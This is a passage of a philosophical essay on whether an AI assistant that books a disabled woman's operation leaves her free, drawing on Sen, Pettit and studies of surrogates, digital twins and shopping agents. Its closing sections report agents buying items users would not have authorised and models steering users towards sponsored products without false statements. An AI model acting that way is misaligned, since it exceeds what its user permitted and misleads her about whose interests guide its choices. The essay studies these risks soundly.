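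Sen could accept much of this, although it looks like the control view with the force of law. MIG's home matched her wishes, but her carers would have stopped her if she had wanted to walk out, so the match did not depend on her wishes in the way that effective freedom requires. Her wishes did have some influence, since the local authority would have looked for another home if she had asked to leave. Lady Hale also had a practical reason for her conclusion, because a finding that someone had been deprived of liberty brought independent checks on their care, and she thought it right to err on the side of caution with such vulnerable people. And Article 5 covers only physical liberty, which she distinguished from a right to do as one pleases.

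Ladan (2021), in *Redefining liberty*, objects to Lady Hale's starting point that liberty must mean the same for everyone. Ladan argues that disability can itself restrict a person's liberty, so care that enables someone to act on her desires may increase it. She cites an earlier case in which the parents of a young woman with a genetic condition locked her bedroom door at night to keep her safe, and the judge found no deprivation of liberty. Ladan's argument fits Ruth's paperwork well, since the assistant makes up for her stiff hands, but it fits the locked door less well because the door also stops the young woman from doing some things she may want to do.

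On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). The decision was unanimous among seven judges, including Lord Hodge, one of the dissenters in 2014. The court held that Northern Ireland's health minister could revise a code of practice so that people without legal capacity could still consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings. Courts must now look at a person's whole situation, including how normal it is, what purpose the restrictions serve and whether the person goes along with them. Someone who lacks the legal capacity to choose where to live may still be able to give valid consent if she understands her circumstances well enough to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. Nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about her feelings.

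The change could affect many people. Authorities in England and Wales had been treating about 400,000 people a year as deprived of liberty under the old test, according to the New Law Journal. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". In *A gilded cage is no longer a cage*, Davidson (2026) asks whether the more flexible approach puts safeguards at risk. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers point out that nobody can appeal to the European Court of Human Rights, because the judgment did not determine any particular person's rights.

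The new ruling gives contentment more weight, but it does not adopt Sen's idea of effective freedom. In the paragraphs quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the judges ask whether a person shows that she accepts her situation, not what she would have chosen. An accurate prediction that MIG would choose her foster home would therefore not count as her consent, although her own expression of contentment might.

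### What this view implies for Ruth

Everyone in this dispute can agree that Ruth is free with respect to her operation when she gives instructions, because her own acceptance determines whether it happens.

If Ruth holds a veto, the view of rights as choices gives a less clear answer. She exercised a right when she took on the assistant, much as people do when they sign a power of attorney, so the assistant does not wrong her by booking the operation. But she did not choose this operation. She can still veto the booking until the hospital gives her old date to someone else. If she has read the record and leaves the booking alone, we can reasonably call that a choice. If she hasn't read it, she has the power to choose but has not used it.

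Without a veto, Ruth has no control over the booking. She may still be able to dismiss the assistant, and so control who answers the next letter. Cohen could say that she has the first of his two values, a world that conforms to her will, but lacks the second. He might add that the second hardly matters for an electricity bill. He would still deny that she was free in the matter, even if the operation was a complete success.

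Begon's position is more favourable to the assistant. She allows people to give up control if they decide to, and she accepts that a preference can be decisive without an act of choice. If Ruth knew what she was handing over and had thought through her preference about the operation, Begon could say that Ruth had control even without a veto. Begon would judge the same system differently if the hospital introduced it for all its patients without consulting them. Ruth would get the same date for her operation, but nobody would have asked her whether she wanted to delegate the decision.

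## The view that freedom must not depend on another's goodwill

Two of Begon's conditions for control come from Pettit, who proposed them while defending Sen. Pettit accepts that a preference can be decisive without an act of choice, but not if it prevails only because someone more powerful allows it to. He could therefore object to Ruth's assistant even if it followed her preferences perfectly, because the firm that supplies it may be able to change it or switch it off.

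### Becoming free by adapting

Pettit begins with content-independence, which means that a person's preference would prevail whichever option it favoured. Suppose a man is in prison and would stay there whatever he wanted. If freedom were only getting what one prefers, he could free himself by coming to like his cell. Pettit, who cites Berlin for this argument, thinks the man's preference has too little power to count as freedom, since the door would stay locked if he changed his mind. He allows that in ordinary speech we might say a contented prisoner is there freely.

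Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, is less strict. He imagines a believer whose state happens to enforce his own religion. The believer's preference has no influence on the law, and he could not have practised a different religion. Sen agrees that the believer has no real freedom of choice, but thinks that being able to live as he prefers is still "a freedom of some importance", which a heretic in the same country lacks. The disagreement doesn't affect Ruth's case, because we are assuming that her assistant would have declined the operation if she had preferred that.

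Pettit argues that a preference must also be favour-independent, meaning that it prevails without depending on goodwill that others could withdraw. (Begon notes that Pettit later called this permit-independence.) He considers someone who keeps displeasing her masters, so that they interfere in much of what she does. She learns to like them, flatter them or hide what she is doing. They then leave her alone, and she gets whatever she prefers. If dependence on their favour did not matter, she would have made herself free by ingratiation and deceit. Pettit finds this as hard to accept as the idea that the prisoner could free himself by liking his cell.

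He adds that we would not call a preference decisive if it could settle a matter only with the favour of a powerful person. This second argument is weaker, because no preference settles anything by itself. Ruth's preference about her knee also needs a surgeon and a free operating theatre. Favour differs from impersonal conditions such as the weather because someone can withdraw it at will, which gives the dependent person a reason to please whoever grants it.

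Pettit accepts that favour-independence comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for other people to impose their will. Ruth's assistant may therefore meet this standard only partly, and we have to judge how much dependence is too much.

### The oil-rich potentate

Pettit's main illustration is a ruler with an enormous oil income who decides, perhaps on a whim, to look after his poor subjects. He sets up generous food centres, hires excellent teachers from abroad, subsidizes helicopters for public travel and flies seriously ill people to the best foreign hospitals. He may be happy for people to turn any of this down, so their preferences can be content-independent. But nothing obliges him to continue, however likely he is to do so.

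On Pettit's account, these people have good prospects of functioning but lack the capability to function. They can expect to eat well and learn to read, but only because one man is willing to pay for it. Pettit thinks this dependence gives a better reason to care about capability than content-independence does. He expects critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson to say that being able to starve or go homeless is a luxury, and not worth having if it means fewer people end up with food and housing. It is harder to dismiss the difference between having a secure supply of food and having one that depends on someone else's goodwill.

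In a variation on the story, people can keep or increase their benefits by fawning on the potentate, his family and his favourites. Pettit finds this repellent, though he grants that it may be better than starving. Cohen had written that anything a person has counts as something he has access to, "no matter how he came to have it". Pettit suspects that Cohen wrote this without considering cases like the potentate's.

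The version with the fawning is more persuasive because it describes a harm that people suffer now. In the original version, nobody has to flatter anyone, and the ruler might be more reliable than an elected government with a tight budget. Someone who still objects must dislike the subjects' position itself, not only the risk that they will lose their helicopters. They could also lose the helicopters if the oil ran out, without anyone using power over them.

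This objection comes from the republican tradition in political thought, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans hold that someone who lives in the power of a master is unfree even if he never interferes with her, because he could do so without having to consider her interests. They call this domination. On Pettit's account, the philosophers Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham rejected this view and held that only actual interference makes people unfree. This let reformers such as Bentham call for the state to treat women and servants as free citizens without demanding major changes to family and employment law, since a wife or servant with a kindly master already counted as free.

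Pettit also considers whether people need only a guarantee of functioning well, with no right to opt out. He answers that anyone with the power to stop people from opting out could presumably stop them from opting in, so they would still have to keep that person's goodwill. This assumes that somebody holds the power. Suppose Ruth set up a monthly payment that nobody, including her and the bank, could ever cancel. She would not need to humour anyone, but the payment would continue whatever she came to prefer. Content-independence and favour-independence are therefore more separate than Pettit suggests, and automation makes it easier to have one without the other.

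### Letting an arrangement run

Neither condition requires Ruth to supervise everything. Her preference can have virtual control, as a client's does when she leaves her stockbroker alone but would step in if he stopped serving her. Suppose the assistant pays every user's electricity bill on the first of the month because its makers chose that date, without considering Ruth's preference. She leaves the date alone because it suits her, but she would change it if she began to run short of money at the start of the month. Her preference therefore has virtual control over the date, even if nobody at the firm knows that she accepts it only as long as it suits her.

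To have virtual control, Ruth must be able to notice when the date stops suiting her and to change it. Someone who puts up with an arrangement because she cannot get out of it lacks virtual control, even if she seems satisfied. So does someone who would object to an arrangement if she knew about it.

Virtual control can also depend on another's goodwill. If the firm lets Ruth change the date only because it happens to be accommodating, she can do so only as long as the firm allows it. Pettit's view of freedom therefore requires both that she is willing to step in when things go wrong and that nobody else can at will take away her power to do so.

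### Sen's three cases

In *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, Sen (2001) thanked Pettit and two other commentators for defending him in some respects and challenging him in others. Qizilbash notes that Sen later treated Pettit's article as a serious objection to the capability approach in *The Idea of Justice*. His main answer compares three cases of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In the first, nobody helps her, so she stays in. In the second, volunteers are always willing to help, so she goes out whenever she wants. In the third, she can also go out whenever she wants, because she has well-paid servants who have to obey her.

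| The woman's situation | Does she have the capability to go out? | Is she free to go out on the republican view, as Sen describes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps her | No | No |
| Volunteers are always willing | Yes | No, because she depends on their goodwill |
| Her servants must obey | Yes | Yes |

Sen accepts that the republican view captures something that capability misses. He agrees that slaves remain slaves even if their choices never conflict with their master's will. But he objects that, on the republican view, a housebound woman is no freer when volunteers help her than when nobody does. He calls this "a huge lacuna" in a theory of justice. He makes the same point about education. Few parents can set up a school, so most depend on public policy for one, but a child with a school nearby is still freer to get an education than a child without one.

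Sen concludes that capability and independence are different aspects of freedom, and that they compete only if we insist on a single idea of it. He adds freedom from actual interference as another aspect. His example is Akbar, who ruled much of India in the sixteenth century and decreed that nobody should suffer interference because of religion. Sen says this guaranteed the effective freedom of a great many people, although they could not have stopped Akbar if he had decided otherwise. Akbar's subjects were in much the same position as the potentate's. Sen emphasizes the freedom they gained, whereas Pettit's concern is that it depended on one man's will.

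The charge that republicans ignore the gain is not quite fair to Pettit. He says in a note to his article that a person possesses freedom as non-domination so far as nobody can arbitrarily interfere in her choices, but enjoys it only so far as she has choices available. The woman with volunteers has more choices available than the woman whom nobody helps, so he can recognize a difference between them. He also says that the potentate's subjects are much better off than before, and denies only that they have the kind of decisive preference that freedom requires.

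The helpers in Sen's 2001 example were volunteers, but in *The Idea of Justice* a social security system may send them instead. This change also makes his criticism look stronger, because few people would accept a theory on which social security does nothing for a disabled woman's freedom. A republican can reject that theory too, since the woman doesn't need anyone's goodwill if the law entitles her to a helper and a court will enforce her claim. Pettit himself, as Qizilbash reports, wants the state to guarantee a basic level of social, medical and judicial security. The republican complaint applies to the volunteers, and to any public scheme in which an official can stop the visits when he likes.

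### Self-respect and disability

Qizilbash argues that the capability approach can also distinguish the volunteers from the servants if we look at more than one functioning. Suppose that the woman can keep her self-respect when she relies on servants to go out, but not when she relies on volunteers. Then only with servants can she achieve one of Sen's lists of functionings that contains both going out and self-respect. Sen often mentions self-respect as something people value, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed her own version of the capability approach, includes the social bases of self-respect in her list of central capabilities.

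This brings the two theories closer together, but only in some cases. A woman who is at ease with her volunteers may keep her self-respect, and under the capability approach there is then no difference between her and the woman with servants, though a republican would still see one. Nussbaum's version depends less on how a particular person feels, because it concerns whether society gives people grounds for self-respect. But in her version dependence is bad because it harms people's standing and dignity, while for Pettit it is a loss of freedom in itself.

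Pettit discusses disability directly in a passage from his 1997 book *Republicanism* that Qizilbash quotes. He says that someone who desperately needs help will not complain about petty interference by her helpers and will try "to placate them at any cost". In *A life of one's own*, De Wispelaere and Casassas (2013) apply this idea to disability policy. They distinguish domination by private people and groups from domination by the state, and they find both in disabled people's lives. An employer may assume that a disabled worker will be less productive. A benefit may require its recipient to expose private details that she finds shameful, or it may depend on a social worker's discretion. De Wispelaere and Casassas think the recipient can object to this discretion even if the social worker always approves the help.

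They favour direct payments, which give disabled people money to hire their own assistants. This moves a person from something like Sen's case of the volunteers towards his case of the servants. They also propose a legal right to challenge every stage of disability policy, from the assessment of needs to the quality and timing of help. They accept that legal action takes knowledge, confidence and energy, and want advocacy services for people who would struggle with it. Ruth, for example, let her refunds lapse to avoid the forms, so she is unlikely to go to court.

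Nussbaum is more willing to accept dependence. She thinks that everyone depends heavily on others at some stages of life, that some people do so throughout, and that justice must also protect carers from a crushing burden. But as Qizilbash points out, she also warns that describing people as needing care can hide that they could manage alone with better design. The same may be true of Ruth's need for her assistant. If the hospital took answers by telephone, her stiff hands would not stop her from accepting an appointment, and she would need less help from anyone.

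### The assistant and the firm that supplies it

Sen sets aside the freedom of the servants in his example. Begon suggests in a note that anyone with ethical worries about employing them could imagine machines in their place. The substitution works well for a machine that the woman owns, such as a powered wheelchair. It takes her out whenever she wants, it has no plans of its own, and nobody can take it back. She may need someone to repair it, but she can choose who does.

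An AI assistant, like the wheelchair, may have no will of its own. If so, it cannot tire of Ruth or resent her, and it has no goodwill to withdraw. But a firm usually runs the assistant on its own computers and under its own terms, and the people in charge of the firm do make decisions. Servants might likewise obey the woman's every order but come from an agency that can replace them, raise their wages or call them back. Their obedience would not make her independent, because the agency would still have power over whether she goes out. Ruth seems to be like the woman with servants if we look only at the software, but she may be closer to the woman with volunteers once we include the provider.

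If the provider withdraws the assistant, Ruth's forms will go undone again. If it raises the price, she may have to pay more or do without. Raising the price is an exercise of domination if the firm does it because it knows that Ruth cannot manage without the assistant. But a firm whose costs have doubled may have little choice, and its customers are then in the same position as the potentate's subjects when the oil runs out.

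A change to the assistant could be worse than either, because Ruth might not notice it. The provider could start to favour clinics that pay it a commission, so that her bookings no longer followed her preferences. The running case assumes that this never happens, but leaves open that it could. Pettit extends freedom as non-domination to cases in which a person's preference takes effect without her making a choice. She has this freedom so far as nobody can arbitrarily interfere in the process by which her preference produces its result. Ruth's assistant is such a process, so if the provider can alter it without regard to her interests, she lacks freedom as non-domination, even though she gets every result she would have chosen and gets it because she would have chosen it.

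The provider's power need not humiliate Ruth. She is unlikely to flatter a large firm, which would probably not notice. She may still adapt in smaller ways, by accepting new terms without reading them or by using only clinics that the assistant can deal with. This is far less degrading than fawning on a ruler's favourites, so Qizilbash's argument from self-respect gives her only a weak reason to complain. Pettit's parallel with the woman who placates her masters is also weaker here, though it still applies to some extent.

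Without the assistant, Ruth would have to ask other people for help. Suppose her nephew used to fill in her forms. He would have seen her bank statements, and she might have felt unable to refuse him money. Paying for an assistant frees her from depending on him, much as direct payments free disabled people from depending on relatives and officials. But she then depends on a firm that does not know her and that she cannot easily persuade.

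How serious this is depends largely on whether Ruth can leave her provider. Sen's servants must obey the woman but can presumably resign, and she is secure because she can afford to hire others. Ruth is similarly secure if another firm can take over her records and if her bank and hospital will deal with its software. If switching would take months of the paperwork she finds exhausting, her provider has much more power over her, even if it has several competitors.

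### Ruth's hold over the provider

Ruth has the same means of control as a stockbroker's client. She can give instructions, threaten dismissal, rely on someone with similar preferences, or accept an arrangement that she would revise if it failed. How much control each gives her depends on which of the three ways of delegating she uses.

| Source of control | Delegation by instruction | Delegation with a veto | Delegation without a veto |
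|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her answer settles each matter | Her past instructions can guide the assistant, and she can correct a mistake | Her past instructions can guide it, but she cannot correct a mistake |
| Fear of dismissal | She can leave if it carries out her decisions badly | The record gives her evidence about whether to leave | She can leave, but may lack evidence that she should |
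| Someone with similar preferences | She rarely needs this for a decision, since she makes it herself | Other users may catch faults that she missed in the record | Other users' complaints may be her main protection |
| Acceptance with review | She can review the arrangement whenever it asks her something | She can let it run and step in over a single decision | She can review only the arrangement as a whole |

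Software with no will of its own does not fear dismissal, so the threat of dismissal has to work on the provider. Losing one customer hardly matters to a large firm, but losing everyone who shares her complaint might. Ruth therefore relies on other users even when the assistant follows her preferences closely. If most of them are healthy people who want cheap bookings, the firm may make changes that suit them and not her. She would be better protected if enough of its customers also had arthritis and hated forms.

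The veto lets Ruth reverse the assistant's decision about her knee, but it does not stop the provider from closing her account the week before the hospital writes. Delegation by instruction leaves the decision with her, but she still needs the provider to carry it out. To depend less on the provider's goodwill, she would need something that limits the provider, such as a contract that requires notice of changes, a right to take her records elsewhere, or a regulator who hears complaints. De Wispelaere and Casassas propose their right of challenge for public services, but their reasons would also support a right to challenge a private firm that disabled people depend on.

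Pettit's test can therefore rank Ruth's options differently from a test based on how often she chooses. One assistant might run on her own computer, where nobody else can alter it. She can switch it off for good but cannot reverse its individual decisions. Another might let her veto any decision but belong to a firm that can rewrite it overnight. The second gives Ruth more opportunities to choose. But if both follow her preferences equally well, Pettit has reason to prefer the first, because her preferences would prevail without anyone's permission.

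## Whether an AI can know and follow what a person would have chosen

So far we have assumed that Ruth's assistant is perfect. A real one could go wrong even if its makers meant well. There may be no fact about what Ruth would have chosen, or there may be one that the assistant fails to discover. The assistant may also do what she would have chosen, but for some other reason, such as a commission.

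### Which hypothetical choice counts

Suppose the hospital's letter arrives on a morning when Ruth has slept badly and her knee hardly hurts. If the assistant asked her immediately, she would turn down the earlier date. If she first read the enclosed leaflet and learned that the next free date was nine months away, she would accept it. If she spent a month discussing it with her sister, she might decide against the operation altogether. What she would have chosen depends on the conditions under which she chooses, and the assistant can follow only one of these choices.

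Doctors have a similar problem with patients who cannot speak for themselves. Many legal systems tell a relative to use "substituted judgment", which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. If the patient was misinformed, the moral claim may be false even when the factual question is answered correctly. For example, people state in many advance directives whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but they often do not realise how few patients survive it. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues used a survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over to examine how such knowledge relates to people's wishes. They warn that someone who asks for CPR because of a false belief about survival may be requesting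 treatment that does not fit her preferences.

This is a reason to prefer an informed choice, but it is hard to say how informed it should be. In the running case, the standard is what Ruth would choose after going through the papers. A surgeon knows far more about knees than the papers contain, and if the assistant asked what Ruth would choose with all the surgeon's knowledge, it might give her the surgeon's choice. It could also defend almost any decision by claiming that she would agree if she knew enough, which would bring back the paternalism the running case excludes.

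Pettit requires that the choice express a disposition Ruth actually has. This rules out the choice she would make after a month with her sister, if the month would change what she cares about. But we cannot use the requirement to choose between her choice before reading the leaflet and her choice after reading it, because she already has both a disposition to refuse when she sees only the date and a disposition to accept when she also sees how long the wait would be.

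Ruth can settle some of this herself. In a footnote, Pettit mentions meta-preferences, such as a preference for going along with what other people want. Ruth could have one about her own choices. She might want the assistant to ignore her moods and follow what she would say with the papers in front of her, but to ask her about surgery. An assistant that followed this instruction would still be following a disposition she has.

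Ruth's preferences may also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably. An assistant that learned Ruth's preferences last year may therefore be acting on ones she no longer has.

A deeper difficulty is that some preferences form only when a person chooses. Ruth knows that she wants to pay her electricity bill, but she may have no settled view about whether an earlier operation is worth giving up a week with her sister until she has to decide. Her decision may then depend on whom she phones first. Suppose she could live through that morning 100 times and would accept the earlier date 60 times. An assistant that always accepted would match her 60 times. One that accepted at random 60% of the time would match her only 52 times on average (0.6 × 0.6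 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Learning more about her beforehand would not help either assistant, because there is nothing more to learn until she decides.

Ruth's deliberation may itself come from a disposition, in which case a good enough model of her might predict the telephone call too. Following that prediction would still give her little power over the outcome, because the model would be predicting an accident of the morning as much as anything she wants.

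### Why accuracy is not enough

Where there is a fact about what a person would have chosen, we need a way to test whether an assistant has discovered it. Counting how often its decisions match what people would have chosen can be very misleading. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people want A and 20 want B. A system that always picks A is right for 80 people, and so is a system that is right for 80% of each group, but the first system is wrong for everyone who wants B.

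| | System that always picks A | System right for 80% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 80 people who want A | 80 get A | 64 get A |
| Of the 20 people who want B | None get B | 16 get B |
| Total matches | 80 | 80 |

Both systems are 80% accurate, but only the second responds to what people want. The first fails the 20 people who want B, and it gives no effective freedom to the 80 people who want A, because they would have got A whatever they preferred.

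Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement that chance would produce given how often each option comes up, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. For the system that always picks A, chance agreement equals the observed 80%, so kappa is 0. The second system picks A for 68 people and B for 32. Chance agreement is then 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or 60.8%, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.608) / (1 − 0.608), or about 0.49.

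Responsiveness also leads to mistakes. Of the 32 people for whom the second system picks B, 16 wanted A. The second system gives no more people what they want than the first does, but someone who cares about effective freedom still has a reason to prefer it. Pettit allows that an arrangement may give a person some control even if it only makes her likely to get what she prefers, so a system that is sometimes wrong may still pass his test.

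### Predicting what patients want

Medicine has the longest record of people trying to choose what someone else would have chosen. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and separately asked their relatives or other surrogates to guess the patients' answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

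The surrogates correctly predicted what patients would choose 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes made no significant difference. In the dementia studies tabulated in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%, so *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) goes too far in treating 68% as a level that surrogates rarely exceed.

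These averages do not show how well surrogates predicted unusual wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives enough detail to work this out for 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who imagined a stroke. In one scenario, the patient could have tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment. Surrogates and patients agreed in 96% of cases, but only five patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates predicted just one of those refusals. A stranger who guessed that every patient wanted the drug would have been right for 195 of the 200, more than the surrogates got right.

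In another scenario, 19 patients preferred a procedure to remove the clot, and surrogates correctly predicted this for two of them. Overall agreement was 76.5%, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.18 down to −0.02 (no better than chance). Surrogates are therefore a low standard for an AI to beat, and beating their average accuracy would prove very little.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a statistical model to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, their patient preference predictor would base its estimate on a survey of many people's circumstances, values and treatment wishes, using the answers of those with similar characteristics to the patient. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first proof of concept that uses machine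 learning, based on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland.

This kind of predictor could be accurate even for people with minority preferences without responding to any individual's preference. Suppose most people who want B are over 80 and most who want A are younger. A system that looked only at age could be right for 80% of each group, like the better system in the table. But if an 85-year-old who wanted B came to want A, the system would still give her B. To find out whether a system responds to a person's preference, we have to know what it would do if her preference changed but her age, religion and education stayed the same.

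Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that could pass this test in principle. It would further train a language model on material from the particular patient, such as her social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues against the proposal, though it agrees that decisions should reflect a patient's own values rather than those of people like her. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends it on the grounds that there is often no medically best option, so the decision depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Ruth's knee is such a case, because an early date is not better for everybody and a doctor cannot tell from the X-ray which date is better for her.

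Tests of personalised predictors have been small. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 people in four workshops to train an AI agent to speak for them in planning their future care, and found 86.7% agreement with the agent. With so few people, the figure cannot show how well the agent would speak for someone with rare wishes. If participants saw the agent's answers before judging them, they may also have accepted answers they would not have given themselves.

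### Copies of particular people

Researchers have done much larger tests of digital twins, which are language models given information about one person to answer questions as she would. The early results looked good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarizes a study that built twins from interviews and compared their answers with the participants' own. Because people do not always answer the same way twice, the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated her own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 would mean that the twins predicted people's answers as well as people repeated them. On a general survey of American attitudes, the interview-based twins scored 0.83, while twins given only demographic details scored 0.74. On economic games, which are closer to the decisions Ruth hands over, the interview-based twins scored 0.66.

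Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and invited the same people back to answer new ones. They scored accuracy by the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Below are the average scores and the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones.

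| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about a person therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, but they did help the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that knows only their background might predict 3 for both. A model that knows much more might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each prediction is still off by one point.

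This helps explain why the earlier results looked better. Those studies used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data, and their measures gave a lot of credit for predicting what most people say. That advantage shrank when the questions were new.

The study's findings suggest that the twins were poor at predicting the answers of people with minority views, though it did not measure this directly. The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, but the more capable GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

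Two of the errors matter especially for delegation. The twins tended to have factual knowledge that their human counterparts lacked, and to choose more rationally. An assistant with this tendency would lean towards what a well-informed Ruth would choose, even if she had asked it to follow what she would actually choose. The twins also accepted algorithms in hiring more readily than the people they copied. If that extends to other uses of AI, a twin is a poor guide to whether the person it copies would want to let it decide.

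In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older language models the Facebook posts of individual users and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave middling answers, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. More text did not reliably help. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4 a person's trait scores, it could turn them into fitting answers fairly well, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. Answering a questionnaire differs from choosing an operation, but these results give Ruth a practical reason to tell her assistant what she wants rather than leave it to infer this from her emails.

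### Agents that buy and bargain

An assistant that acts for someone must turn her preferences into decisions, and small errors can multiply in the process. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents played the part of human customers using an online shopping assistant. An agent and a person picked exactly the same product in only 1.3% of cases. This measure is strict, since a shop may sell many nearly identical items and a customer may not mind which she gets. A more telling result is that the agents put something in the basket in 76 of 80 sessions where they were free to buy nothing.

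Deciding what someone would like is also different from deciding whether she would want an agent to buy it without asking. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, had 15 people judge 270 imagined purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. Each person took the role of an assigned shopper and said whether an agent should leave the item alone, ask first or buy it. The 16 language models tested often bought items that the participants would not have let them buy, including when the item was a poor fit and when the model had recorded that important information was missing. However, the models had been told that the user did not want interruptions and that only recommending an item would leave the job unfinished.

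Shimizu and colleagues found that people drew the line in different places, and that a simple program could learn where each person drew it. Given 30 to 40 of a person's judgements, the program predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79 (ranging from 0.61 to 0.93 across people). No combination of model and standing instruction did as well, even when the researchers picked the best one for each person. This is better evidence that a program can respond to individuals than any group average could be. Two of the 15 people were also co-authors, but leaving them out did not change the main comparisons with human judgement.

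However, what the program learned about one kind of purchase did not carry over to the other, which limits how far the result applies to Ruth. She may pay 40 bills in a year but will have at most a few knee operations in her life, so the assistant has the fewest past choices to learn from where a mistake would matter most.

The most realistic trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded the belongings of the company's employees. Sixty-nine employees were each interviewed for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then struck 186 deals without consulting them, and the employees exchanged the real goods. They were broadly satisfied. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic saw this as an uncannily accurate model of his taste. The agent did match his taste, but he presumably had less use for a second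 identical snowboard.

The trial did not compare the agents' deals with what each person would have agreed to, so we can't tell how people with unusual wishes did. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices once the analysis allowed for the higher prices they had asked for. The asking prices do seem to have affected the final prices. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues that suggests instructions can matter more. Results varied more when people wrote prompts for agents to negotiate with than when people negotiated in person.

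An agent's behaviour can depend on whom it serves, at least when people differ greatly. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, invented shoppers who would pay between $50 and $500 for headphones and described them to an agent without stating the amount. Another model read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated what the shopper would pay. Its estimates rose one for one with the true figure and were off by $48 on average.

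Knowing what someone wants is still not enough to get it for her. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 simulated negotiations in which language models played both the users and the agents. Some agents received a full statement of their user's preferences and bargained alone, while others had to learn the preferences by talking to the user. The agents that had to ask won 13.7% more on average, although they started out knowing less. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The simulated users' preferences fitted a formula, so the result concerns how well agents pursue a goal, not whether they can discover an unusual one.

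A trial with real people has the same limit. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three and could use AI in different roles. They preferred an adviser (44%) to a delegate that acted for them (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total winnings. People who turned down an adviser's suggestions may have been making mistakes, or they may have wanted something other than the highest total, and the scores don't show which.

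### What drives the decision

Even if the assistant correctly predicts what Ruth would choose, she has effective freedom only if it acts as it does because she would choose it. Human surrogates often don't meet this condition. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. The couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed in respecting each other's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside.

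The firm that supplies Ruth's assistant may have an interest in which clinic she uses for her knee, even though the assistant itself has none. Language models do recommend sponsored products when their instructions favour those products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on this with 12 models and found that a short request from the user removed the effect in all of them, except for sponsored products that harm the buyer. This is reassuring for someone who reads the recommendations and suspects a problem, but Ruth delegates so that she does not have to read them. She would need to put the request in her standing instructions before she had any reason to be suspicious.

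She would also find it hard to notice the problem afterwards, because if the assistant books a good clinic for the commission, every line in its record may still be true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that advertising inside an AI's answer can influence people without containing anything false.

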